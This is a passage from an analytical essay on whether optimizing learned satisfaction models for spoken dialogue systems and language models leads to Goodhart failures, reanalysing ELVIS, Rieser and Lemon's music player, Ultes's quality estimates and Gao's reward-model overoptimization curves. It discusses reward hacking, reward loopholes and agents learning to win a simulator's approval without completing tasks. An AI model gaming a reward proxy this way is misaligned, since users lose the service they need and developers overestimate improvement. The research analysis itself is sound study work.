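| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rejection rate | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Barge-in rate | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| System turns | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
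| Elapsed time (seconds) | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |

Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points, from 27.5 to 31.7 (F = 4.07, p = 0.047). Each person made three calls, which are not independent because a generous rater will probably be generous each time. Walker's p-value seems to account for this, since it matches an analysis with one average score for each of the 79 people, whereas treating all 237 calls as independent would give 0.045. If so, a 95 percent interval for the rise runs from about 0.1 to 8.3 points. Callers were probably more satisfied, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

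The comparison between training and test was not randomized either. Nobody called the old version during the test, so something other than the policy may also have changed. With six people, the average also depends heavily on who takes part. If one person rates every call six points higher than others would, the average rises by a full point.

### Does the formula explain the rise?

Very little of it. Reported completion rose by 0.09. It is a yes-or-no measure, so its standard deviation in training was √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.36, and the predicted gain from completion is

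0.27 × 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.07 standard deviations of satisfaction

No other term in the formula raises the predicted score. Recognition was slightly worse, rejections were unchanged, and people interrupted more, which lowers the score. The formula can therefore account for a rise of at most 0.07, apart from rounding in the table. If ratings had a standard deviation of 6 points, that would be 0.4 points, about a tenth of the reported rise. The completion figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 calls. A rate of 0.94 means 17 successes, and the training rate would have given about 15.

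The overall barge-in rate in training, 0.18, cannot be an average of the rates for the two styles, 0.08 and 0.09. Walker's averages suggest that the rates were calculated in two ways. Dividing barge-ins by all utterances reproduces the rates for the two styles, while dividing them by the caller's turns alone reproduces the overall and test rates. Per caller turn, the rate still rose, from about 0.17 with system-initiative in training to 0.30 in the test. (The overall elapsed time doesn't fit its two parts well either, for no obvious reason.) The 1998 comparison treated interruptions as a possible sign of confidence, because system-initiative callers interrupted twice as often on their third call as on their first. If that is right, the formula may have penalized the test calls for something satisfied callers tended to do.

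The mismatch is larger when the test is compared with the system-initiative training calls. Training favored this style mainly because of its recognition score of 0.88. In the test, ELVIS used the style in every call and scored only 0.81, perhaps because these six people were harder to recognize. Assuming again a standard deviation of 0.15 for recognition, the lower score reduces predicted satisfaction by 0.25 standard deviations, and better completion adds back only 0.05. The formula therefore predicts that test callers would be about 1.2 points less satisfied than the system-initiative callers in training, even before it counts the extra interruptions, but they were 2.8 points more satisfied.

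The ratings from training explain more of the rise than the formula does. Switching every call to system-initiative should add 1.4 points, the difference between 28.9 and 27.5. In Fromer's data, the versions that read the first message scored about 0.7 points above the average of the three reading strategies. The remaining rise of roughly 2 points may be due to new callers, chance or something else that had changed.

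Reported satisfaction went up, so the test is evidence against reward hacking. It is weak evidence for the milder claim that the prediction stops tracking satisfaction. The error was in an unexpected direction, since callers were happier than the formula would suggest. The mismatch could also be chance, because a true rise of 0.4 points is just inside the interval. A developer who had skipped the survey and applied the formula to the 18 new calls would have concluded that training had achieved almost nothing.

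### Why cross-validation could not settle the matter

Before training the policy, Walker checked the formula by repeatedly fitting it to 90 percent of the dialogues and testing it on the rest. It explained 37 percent of the variance in the dialogues used for fitting and 38 percent (standard error 6 points) in those held back. She therefore assumed that the formula would generalize to new ELVIS dialogues.

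But the held-back calls came from the same random mixture of strategies as the rest, so a large error on a rare type of call would barely affect the fit measured on them. Suppose that 2 percent of the recorded calls belong to a type that the formula overrates by 8 points. These errors add only 0.02 × 8² = 1.3 to the average squared error. If ratings have a variance of 36, this lowers R² by less than 4 percentage points, which is within the standard error. If a policy made every call one of this type, the formula would overrate all of its calls by 8 points.

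Walker also held out dialogues for testing rather than users, so the data used to fit the formula often included other calls by the person whose rating it was predicting. When Engelbrecht and Möller held out whole users, their formulas explained far less of the variation in ratings than before.

The danger was limited for ELVIS because the system had tried all the strategies in the learned policy during training and couldn't produce new ways of handling calls.

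### The limits Walker gave

Walker listed several limits, including that all the callers were novices. Their preferences, and therefore the formula, might change with experience, as the results for ANNIE also suggest.

The tasks were fixed and the folders small, so the learned strategies might not suit an inbox with hundreds of messages. Starting to read the first message wastes little time if callers can interrupt, but a system that didn't allow interruptions might have learned a different strategy. Training also hadn't settled on a summarizing strategy when she tested the policy.

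Walker defended using the formula as the reward by arguing that people could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so rewarding completion alone would not have distinguished the strategies. She also acknowledged that there were few enough strategies to compare in an ordinary experiment.

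## A music player whose formula was refitted after training

In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) refitted their formula after training a system that helps drivers find songs by voice and on a screen. Walker had not done this with calls from the trained version of ELVIS, and 18 calls would have been too few. Users preferred the music player's trained policy, and the refitted weights were nearly the same for both policies in the trial. But the reward rose more than ten times as much as users' ratings.

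### Recordings from six hidden operators

No working music player existed yet, so Rieser and Lemon began with a Wizard-of-Oz study. Six operators acted as the system for 21 users, who searched for songs and built playlists while driving in a simulator. The operators could say what they liked and show search results on the screen. A program imitated speech recognition errors by deleting words from 40 percent of the users' transcribed utterances before the operators saw them. The study produced 72 dialogues, according to *Chapter 6. Data Collection in a Wizard-of-Oz Experiment*, Al Rahbi's lecture slides about Rieser and Lemon's book on the project.

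The operators had no obvious best strategy. An earlier account of the project, *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008), quotes an operator who answered a driver's request for Madonna by displaying 1,711 items. Users said too much information distracted them, but they also gave longer dialogues lower ratings. Each extra question shortens the list but lengthens the dialogue, so the system has to balance the two.

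The target of the regression was "task ease", the average of two survey answers about whether the task was easy and whether the user had trouble finding the information. This is narrower than the survey total used for ELVIS. The result was

Task ease = 1.58 + 0.12 · completion + 0.09 · screen score − 0.20 · length

Length is measured in turns, and an annotator judged completion by hand. The screen score is the average of four survey answers about how the system presented information, such as whether the lists contained the right amount. The formula explains only 14 percent of the variance, or 12 percent after adjustment for the number of predictors.

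For training, Rieser and Lemon dropped the constant and multiplied the weights by about 100:

Reward = 11.8 · completion + 8.7 · screen score − 20.2 · length

A simulated user can't fill in a survey, so they also needed a substitute for the screen score. They fitted a curve that relates the score to the number of items on the screen, and it peaks at 14.8 items. The scores that they print for lists of 10 and 175 items imply that the curve is roughly

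screen score = 7.26 − 0.0298 · (items − 14.8)²

A separate line for items read aloud gives higher scores than the line for items shown on screen when a list has fewer than three items, and lower scores when it has more than three.

This reward has loopholes. In the published examples, completing the task earns 118 points and reading out the chosen song earns another 38, while every turn subtracts 20. A successful dialogue of eight turns without a list therefore scores below zero, which is worse than hanging up at once. The examples also add up the scores of all presentations, so a system that kept showing the same list of 14 songs would gain 43 points each time (63 for the list minus 20 for the turn). The learned policy exploited neither loophole, because it had no way to hang up and users presumably moved the dialogue along by choosing from the list.

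### The trial

The policy learned from about 20,000 dialogues with a simulated user, whose replies followed frequencies in the recordings. In each situation the system could ask for another detail, confirm what it had heard in one of two ways, or present its results aloud or on the screen. It distinguished 112,128 situations, so, unlike ELVIS, it could find strategies that were not in its recordings. The final policy presents results as soon as there are few enough, up to three aloud or about 15 on the screen.

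For comparison, Rieser and Lemon built a policy that imitates the average operator. It always uses the screen for four or more results, as the operators tended to do. No pattern explained when the operators chose to present results, so the policy presents them at random 48 percent of the time and otherwise follows hand-written rules. It has no upper limit on list length.

Seventeen people then did six tasks with each policy, which gave 204 dialogues. They typed their requests in English while counting objects in a driving simulation.

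| Average | Imitation of operators | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease (out of 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of presentation | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Screen presentation | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Spoken presentation | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |
| Turns | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Items on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −628 | 38 |

All the differences in ratings are significant at the 0.001 level, though this may somewhat overstate their significance if the tests treated six dialogues by one person as independent. The design is still much better than that of the ELVIS test, because the same people rated both policies, so a few generous raters can't explain the difference. Ratings also rose for timing and future use, which the reward did not include. Women clearly preferred the learned policy, while men's ratings of the two policies differed less.

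The 2008 paper gives a larger figure, a 49 percent rise in task ease over the original operators. It compares different people speaking different languages, on rating scales of different lengths, so the gain of 0.73 points within the trial is a safer estimate. (The same comparison lists the imitation policy at 0.63 of the maximum, although 4.78 out of 7 is 0.68.)

### Why the reward rose so much more than the ratings

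The average reward rose by 666 points. The reward is the task-ease formula multiplied by 100, so this is a predicted gain of 6.7 points on the operators' five-point scale, where the largest possible gain is 4. The actual gain was 0.73 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.5 on a five-point one. The reward and satisfaction both rose, but by the standard of comparing predicted with reported gains, the reward had stopped tracking satisfaction.

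Shorter dialogues account for 16 of the 666 points, and completion could contribute at most 118. The rest comes from the curve for list length. In one dialogue with the imitation policy, a user asked for a blues song and got a list of 175 titles, which the user ignored. The reward for this dialogue was −6,577, and the user rated its task ease 2 out of 7. Another user asked the learned policy for blues, soon got a list of ten titles and clicked on one. The reward was 152 and the rating was 6. The better dialogue got the higher reward, but the two were 67 points apart on the formula's scale, while the ratings differed by 4. Ten dialogues like the first would be enough to produce the imitation policy's entire average of −628.

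A simulated dialogue went further still. The imitation policy displayed a long list of rock songs, and the reward was

−141.4 (seven turns) + 118 (completion) + 8.7 × (4.33 − 2151.23) = −18,701

Rieser and Lemon give the length of this list as 142 in one place and 238 in another. On the reconstructed curve, a score of −2,151 corresponds to about 284 items, close to the longest list in their simulated tests (283).

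The curve goes wrong because a quadratic can fall without limit, well below the lowest survey rating of 1. When an operator in the original study displayed 142 versions of "Layla", the user rated the screen presentation 1, but the curve gives such a list about −475. This is a clear example of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal failure, since the curve may be reasonable for lists of 10 or 20 items but is absurd for lists of 200. Rieser and Lemon describe the trial as an almost 18-fold gain in reward, but that ratio means very little because one reward is positive and the other is negative.

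The absurd penalties probably did no harm here and may have helped. If the screen score had stayed within the survey's limits of 1 and 5, the worst possible list would have lowered the reward by about 35 points (8.7 × 4), less than the penalty for two extra turns. A policy trained on that reward might have displayed 175 titles to avoid asking two more questions. The exaggerated curve prevented this, and the trial suggests that users were better off.

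### Three formulas for task ease

After the trial, Rieser and Lemon fitted the task-ease formula again, separately for each policy:

Operators: 1.58 + 0.12 · completion + 0.09 · screen score − 0.20 · length

Imitation policy: 3.50 + 0.54 · screen score − 0.34 · length

Learned policy: 3.80 + 0.49 · screen score − 0.36 · length

The two new formulas explain 55 and 48 percent of the variance (adjusted), far more than the original. Their overlap with each other is 0.98 on an R² scale, where 1 means identical predictions. Their overlap with the original formula is only 0.22, after completion is removed from the original. Rieser and Lemon call the reward model "relatively stable" across the three data sets, but the 0.22 overlap suggests that this is an overstatement.

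Task completion dropped out of the refitted formula because users completed almost every task in the trial, and a measure that hardly varies can't explain differences in ratings. Users may still care about completing tasks as much as before.

Comparing the other weights takes care because the operators' users rated on a five-point scale and the trial's users on a seven-point scale. If the weights were in rating points, converting to the seven-point scale would change the weight on length from −0.20 to −0.30 per turn, which is close to the new values. The weight on the screen score would stay the same, because the screen score and task ease would be rescaled together. The change of scale could therefore explain most of the change in the weight on length, but none of the fivefold rise in the weight on screen presentation.

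However, the published weights are probably per standard deviation, not in rating points. A least-squares formula has to give the average rating when every predictor is at its average. If the weights are in rating points, the imitation policy's formula gives 3.98 instead of the actual average, 4.78. Converting the weights from standard deviations to points gives −0.20 per turn and 0.53 per point of screen score, and the constant then has to be 3.50, which is the published value. The same check on the learned policy's formula misses by 0.3 if the weights are per standard deviation and by 0.9 if they are in points. The operators' formula can't be in rating points either, because 14 turns would subtract 2.8 from a constant of 1.58, and most of their dialogues were longer than that.

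Weights per standard deviation don't depend on the length of the rating scale, so that problem disappears. But the reward seems to have subtracted, for each turn, the amount that the regression had attributed to a whole standard deviation of dialogue length. Training therefore probably penalized long dialogues more heavily than the reports from the operators' users justified.

With 72 dialogues, a weight per standard deviation has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Chance could explain the change in the weight on length, but is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.09 to about 0.5 in the weight on screen presentation. The original formula underestimated how closely task ease goes with good presentation, at least under the conditions of the trial. In points, one step on the screen score is worth almost three turns in the imitation policy's formula, but less than half a turn in the reward. The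 exaggerated curve had pushed the policy in the same direction as this higher weight would, so the two errors seem to have partly cancelled.

Both new formulas were fitted to data from the same 17 people, doing similar tasks in the same language, and only the policy differed. Their agreement is evidence that a change of policy does not by itself change the weights. In the weather service, by contrast, Hajdinjak and Mihelič found that almost no predictors remained after a change of policy. The new formulas' poor overlap with the original can't be attributed to optimization, because nearly everything changed between the operators' study and the trial, including the users, the language, the music database and the way people entered their requests. It does mean that the formula used for the reward poorly described the people who later judged the result.

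### Prediction errors

Rieser and Lemon also measured how far predictions were from individual ratings, using the root mean squared error. Unlike a squared correlation, this error increases if the average prediction is wrong. The last column gives the error from always guessing the average rating. Its values are computed from the published standard deviations and, for the operators, estimated from the fit.

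| Formula fitted to | Tested on | Error in points | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Operators | 0.82 (of 5) | about 0.88 |
| Imitation policy | Imitation policy | 1.27 (of 7) | 1.84 |
| Learned policy | Learned policy | 1.06 (of 7) | 1.44 |
| Learned policy | Imitation policy | 1.23 (of 7) | 1.84 |
| Imitation policy | Learned policy | 1.03 (of 7) | 1.44 |

The first three rows use held-back dialogues from the same data set. The last row matters most for optimization because it applies a formula fitted to an untrained policy to the dialogues of a trained one. Its error of 1.03 is no larger than the error of the learned policy's own formula on held-back dialogues. Given that error and the scatter in the ratings, the formula can't have misjudged the learned policy's average by more than about 0.2 points, which is small compared with the gain of 0.73.

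From the published averages, the imitation policy's formula, with its weights converted to points, predicts a gain of 0.40 from the better screen score and 0.15 from shorter dialogues, or 0.55 in total. Users reported a gain of 0.73. The prediction is again too low, but it is a far better match than the ELVIS formula's.

Most of that success depends on the screen score, which is a survey answer. People who are in a good mood or who rate everything highly will give high marks for both screen presentation and task ease, so some of the 0.98 overlap may reflect how 17 people fill in questionnaires. Without the survey answer, the formula predicts a gain of 0.15, about a fifth of what users reported. A developer who wanted to stop collecting ratings would have to use the curve instead. The curve produced nearly all of the gain in training, but Rieser and Lemon did not check it against the new ratings,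 because the refits and error measurements use the real screen scores.

### A valid first estimate

Rieser and Lemon conclude that a formula fitted to Wizard-of-Oz recordings is a "valid first estimate" of what real users prefer, and that formulas from a working system are more reliable. In a third paper on the project, *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation* (2008), they state that the original formula predicts accurately despite its low fit. The published errors do not support much confidence in this. The ratings varied so little that guessing the average every time would do almost as well as a formula with an error of 0.82 points. The 2011 article also reports no test of the original formula on the trial's dialogues, which would have been the most direct test of a reward after optimization.

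"First estimate" is still a fair description of the formula, because it pointed training in a useful direction. It had the right signs for length and presentation, and training the policy required little more than that.

The improvement is less impressive because the baseline was poor. It chose when to present results almost at random and then displayed 175 titles to a driver, flaws that a designer could quickly fix. A rule that never shows more than 15 items might have achieved much of the gain without any learning. The average of six operators' behavior may also be a worse policy than most of them followed individually. Rieser and Lemon found that the operators with the highest ratings varied their behavior the most, and an average can't reproduce that variation. When a policy starts this far from the best available, proxy and goal usually improve together, as in the early stage of training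 that Karwowski and colleagues describe. The trial is much weaker evidence of what would happen if training continued from a good policy.

Rieser and Lemon used typed input to keep recognition errors out of the results, but this also removed another possible conflict. With speech, the system can save a turn by not confirming what it heard, at the risk of playing the wrong song. The reward weighs completion against length in this situation, but the trial had almost no failures, so it provides little evidence of whether the reward does this correctly.

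These results do not support a blanket claim that maximizing a satisfaction model makes users less satisfied. Users preferred the learned policy on every question they answered, even though the formula fitted badly, one of its inputs came from a curve that was wildly wrong for long lists, and the policy was free to behave in ways the operators never had. The results give more support to the weaker claim that the prediction stops tracking satisfaction, since the reward overstated the gain by a factor of more than ten. But a formula fitted to ratings of the imitation policy predicted ratings of the learned policy about as well as could be expected, so changing the policy does not always make the prediction unreliable.

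Rieser and Lemon optimized only once, although they planned to retrain on improved formulas from users of a deployed system. A second round would have been a harder test because the obvious mistakes of the imitation policy would be gone, and a developer who used the refitted formula unchanged would give the new policy no reward for playing the right song.

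## What tests with simulated users can and cannot show

Rieser and Lemon trained their policy with simulated users and then had real people rate it. Many studies of dialogue policies test only with simulated users, which are programs that play the caller. A simulated user can have a goal, such as finding a cheap hotel, so a researcher can check whether the system met that goal. But it has no satisfaction of its own, so any satisfaction score for a simulated call comes from a formula or other model that the researcher applies to the log.

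### Scoring a policy by its own reward

If the model that scores the simulated dialogues is also the reward, the test is circular. Unless training fails, a policy trained on that reward will score higher than one trained for something else, whether or not people would like it better. In the earlier example of hurried calls, a simulation scored by the fitted formula would show the predicted gain of 3.4 points and could not reveal that the real gain was 0.4.

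In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker used a simulated user to train policies for a bus-information system. One reward was based on task success and the other on an automatic estimate of interaction quality. Experts rate interaction quality from 1 to 5 on recorded dialogues, as a steadier substitute for users' own ratings. The researchers expected the policy trained on estimated quality to achieve higher quality than the one trained on success, with about the same success rate. It completed 56 percent of tasks, against 45 percent for the success-trained policy (not a significant difference), and its estimated quality averaged 2.0 against 1.5, so they considered both expectations met.

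The simulation tests the expectation about success, because training on the quality estimate could have produced a policy that failed callers. The expectation about quality would hold for nearly any score that training can raise, even a count of how often the system says "please". The researchers acknowledge that assessing satisfaction requires real users.

Scoring the policy with a second formula helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two formulas fitted to the same recordings will probably share much of their confounding. Language models that play the user have the same problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) keeps its simulator fixed and uses the simulator's "thoughts and reactions" to coach an agent during training, but those reactions are still predictions about people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulator tends to agree with the agent's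 errors, the agent can learn to win its approval without completing the task.

### The 37 percent gain in flight booking

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, trained policies on 697 recorded dialogues from four flight-booking systems. The reward used real callers' survey answers, with relative weights from a PARADISE analysis. It also included large bonuses for completing the task and a small penalty for each step.

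The researchers then tested the policies on simulated callers, using a different score. It gives 25 points for each of four items the system obtains (origin, destination, date and time) and another 25 for each item it confirms, and it subtracts 1 point for each system action. The best learned policy scored 114.2 and the best existing system 83.2, a gain of 37 percent. A later paper by the same group describes this score as derived from PARADISE, but the researchers chose the point values by judgment, and the score includes no satisfaction ratings.

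The method combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the recorded systems, but the winning policy, which scored 114.2, used only imitation and so did not maximize a reward. Versions with some reinforcement learning scored between 96 and 101. The 37 percent figure is therefore not evidence about what happens when a policy maximizes a satisfaction formula.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (2008), Henderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight systems and more accurate annotations. Both analyses treated the existing systems' calls as ending at the first flight offer, where the learned policies ended theirs.

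| Score | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy | 114.2 | 140.3 |
| Imitation only | 114.2 | 138.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | No figure | 34.9 |
| Best existing system | 83.2 | 148.9 |
| Average existing system | 53.0 | 127.1 |

In the new analysis, the best existing system beat every learned policy. Henderson and colleagues think its better speech recognition could explain this.

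A little reinforcement learning now helped, but too much was harmful. The policy that relied on it entirely kept asking for information that callers had already given, and started calls with actions that belong at the end. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the recorded systems had taken those actions only in relatively successful calls. If so, this is Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure, because the actions accompanied success but did not cause it. But the error was in estimating which actions lead to reward, so even a perfect satisfaction formula would not have prevented it.

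The existing systems' scores came from calls with real people, while the learned policies' scores came from simulated calls, so a simulator that was easier than real callers could produce a gain by itself. In 2005, one policy scored 96.0 with one simulator and 105.7 with another, a difference of almost a third of the reported 31-point advantage. Modern simulators can also be too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people but up to 77.8 percent with language models playing customers, which volunteered information and tolerated mistakes.

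### What real users thought

In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson (2006) adapted a learned flight-booking policy to TownInfo, a guide to hotels, bars and restaurants. For example, they replaced the question about destination city with one about type of food. Eighteen people each did five tasks with the adapted policy and five with a hand-written one.

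| Average | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported task completion | 67.6% | 81.8% |
| System turns | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| User preference (out of 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Reward | 60.5 | 74.9 |

The gains in completion and length are statistically significant, but the difference in preference is not. Preference is the measure closest to satisfaction, since it comes from questions about ease, expected behavior and future use. The reward is 100 points for reported completion minus one per system turn, and it rose by 24 percent. (The other averages in the table imply rewards of 52.7 and 70.2, which would be a gain of 33 percent.)

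The trial was too small to establish the weaker claim, even though the reward rose while satisfaction stayed flat. Suppose satisfaction follows the weights in ELVIS's 1998 formula, 0.21 on completion and −0.15 on time. Completion rose by about a third of a standard deviation, which would add 0.07 standard deviations to satisfaction. If turns stand in for time and have a standard deviation of 6, the shorter calls would add another 0.08. The predicted gain is then 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.15 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 90 calls per policy, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so the trial can't distinguish the predicted gain from no gain.

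Lemon and colleagues conclude that their results with real users are consistent with their results in simulation. Learned policies did better in both, but the two tests used different tasks, measures and comparison policies. The learned policy skipped questions that were causing trouble and confirmed less often than the hand-written one, whereas the simulation score rewards filling and confirming every item. Skipping a question did little harm in TownInfo because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants.

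### Success against speed in six domains

Simulation is better suited to examining how a reward's weights affect a policy's behavior. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best balance between task success and dialogue length in six domains. For each domain, they trained a policy that could work with different balances, tested it on simulated users at nine balances, and chose one balance by hand from the resulting curves. They then trained new policies with the usual reward, which is 20 points for success minus one per turn, and with a reward that used the chosen balance.

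| Domain | Chosen reward for success | Turns, usual → chosen | Success, usual → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 6.4 → 6.3 | 88.8% → 86.2% |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 8.1 → 8.2 | 75.1% → 79.8% |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 8.0 → 8.0 | 66.7% → 69.4% |
| Televisions | 30 | 7.4 → 7.4 | 75.7% → 80.5% |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 8.5 → 9.1 | 62.4% → 65.7% |
| Laptops | 47 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 44.6% → 54.6% |

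(The paper's text gives the two San Francisco domains the opposite weights.) The chosen rewards for success differ by a factor of more than three, although the researchers regard the lowest as a mistake. They chose the weights by looking at success and length, not satisfaction, so the spread doesn't show that people shopping for laptops care more about success than people looking for restaurants, even though it seems to count against using one fixed formula everywhere.

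The spread seems to come more from training. In the laptop domain, the policy trained with the chosen reward earns 0.546 × 20 − 8.7 = 2.2 points on the *usual* reward, while the policy trained on the usual reward earns 1.4. In all six domains, the policy trained with the larger reward for success does better on both rewards, although only narrowly for San Francisco restaurants. The larger reward apparently helped the algorithm learn from a limited number of dialogues.

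A formula that described users perfectly might therefore still be a poor training signal. A developer can change its weights to make training work better, but should still use the original formula to predict satisfaction. Inexact weights may not always be a problem, since the curves show little change in the success rate once the weight on success passes a certain point.

### A quality estimate trained on bus calls

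The strongest counter-evidence from simulation is an estimate of interaction quality that transferred to new tasks. In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, Ultes (2020) trained a neural network on 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus-information service. The network's inputs describe the interaction, such as whether the recognizer understood the caller or the system repeated a question, but not the caller's goal. On held-back calls, its estimates were within one point of experts' ratings 94 percent of the time.

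Ultes then used the estimate as a reward in five other domains: restaurants and hotels in two cities, and laptops. The reward was five points for each quality point above 1, minus one per turn. The comparison policy had the usual reward for success. The table gives averages over the five domains when the simulator corrupted 0, 15 or 30 percent of the user's input.

| Outcome | Reward | 0% errors | 15% errors | 30% errors |
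|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Success | 98% | 92% | 83% |
| Task success | Quality estimate | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| Estimated quality | Success | 3.31 | 3.02 | 2.78 |
| Estimated quality | Quality estimate | 3.48 | 3.20 | 2.97 |
| Turns | Success | 5.76 | 7.13 | 8.20 |
| Turns | Quality estimate | 5.47 | 6.52 | 7.66 |

The computer measures task success independently of the estimate, by checking the result against the simulated user's goal. Task success hardly changed, which is good evidence that the estimate transferred without teaching policies to abandon the task. The number of turns is a direct count, but both rewards penalize longer dialogues. The rise in estimated quality is not independent evidence, because the same network produced both the scores and the reward.

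Policies trained on an older, less accurate estimator gained 0.31 to 0.42 points in estimated quality, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for policies trained on the newer one. Larger gains would be expected if the policies were partly exploiting estimation errors, but the older estimator may also react more strongly to real improvements. Scoring each policy with the other estimator would have been a useful check, but Ultes reports only scores from the estimator used in training.

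In the earlier experiments that Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues report in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, success sometimes fell. For Cambridge hotels with a 15 percent error rate, training on the older estimate raised estimated quality from 2.69 to 3.21 but lowered success from 79 to 66 percent. Callers would probably mind the extra failures, even if the calls failed a little faster.

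In the same paper, Ultes and colleagues also trained dialogue policies for a Cambridge restaurant system through telephone calls with people recruited online. These users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6, which provides evidence independent of the quality estimate. Training on the estimate gave about the same success rate as training on success, and slightly higher satisfaction ratings. Training directly on the ratings also worked well. The estimate's advantage is tentative because there were only two policies for each reward and the paper gives no significance test for the ratings.

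Even task success depends on how the simulator behaves. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that when simulated users disclosed too much, an agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call in its successful dialogues, for the same reward. The benchmark did not measure the effect on trained policies, but a policy trained with such users would have less incentive to ask for information that real people leave out.

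### Hiding the true satisfaction function

Simulation becomes much more informative about Goodhart's law if the researcher invents the true satisfaction function and hides it from the learner:

1. Give each simulated caller a level of difficulty that affects both the course of the call and satisfaction. Include effects that a linear formula can't represent, such as a dislike of quick failures.
2. Record a few hundred calls with an ordinary policy, and generate survey answers from the true function plus noise.
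3. Fit a satisfaction formula using only the measures that a real system would log.
4. Train a policy on the formula, pausing regularly to run new calls and plot both predicted and true satisfaction.

A growing gap between the curves would support the weaker claim, and a fall in true satisfaction below its starting level would be reward hacking. The researcher could then remove the confounding or make the true function linear to see which change closes the gap.

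Researchers already use this design for language models. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, and a smaller "proxy" model learns to imitate it (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the design to instruction-following, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

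In an early dialogue experiment, described in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) used a known formula to score 600 simulated calls to a restaurant guide. The formula rewarded correct items and penalized wrong items, missing items and turns. They then fitted two rewards to these scores. The fitted rewards depended on how many items the system had filled and confirmed, but not on how many were correct.

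Policies trained on the fitted rewards averaged 0.13 and 0.06 by the known formula, while a policy trained on the exact scores averaged 0.01. The margins of error are about 0.1, so the fitted rewards did no detectable harm. They may have helped, because they gave feedback after every turn instead of only at the end.

This is evidence against the claim, but the conditions were favorable. The system that produced the recorded dialogues chose its actions at random, which limits confounding, and the true satisfaction function was a simple weighted sum. El Asri and colleagues also tested only the final policies, so their results don't show whether the fitted and true scores diverged during training. Repeating the study with difficult callers and a less random recorded system would be a harder test, but the result would still depend on how closely the invented satisfaction function matched real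 people's satisfaction.

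## Predicted user approval as a reward for language models

The early dialogue studies gave their policies few options and surveyed users only once after training, so they could not show whether satisfaction would have kept rising or had already begun to fall. Companies that train language models optimize a learned predictor of human approval much harder, and researchers have measured the results at many points during optimization.

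Training a language model on predicted approval can fail in two ways. The predicted score can rise while people rate the model no higher, or people can give high ratings to answers that don't serve their interests, as when programmers approved of Copilot's confident wrong answers. In the second case, the predictor may be working perfectly. The claim about satisfaction models concerns only the first failure, so some of the best-known incidents with language models are weak evidence for it because they are examples of the second.

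### A score that rises and then falls

Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts these choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton saved money by replacing human judges with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

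The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. If the model now always gives one of two answers that used to be equally likely, KL is log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

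With the distance d defined as √KL, the gold score, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n score would peak at an n of about 150 and return to its starting level at an n of about 24 million.

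Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. Studies in this literature rarely test a curve's predictions beyond the data used to choose it.

The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the predicted gain was too large well before the gold score peaked. The prediction therefore stops tracking the goal early. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, is a stricter condition because the gold score must fall below its starting level, which happens much later, if at all. A developer who stops near the peak has a better model but overestimates the improvement.

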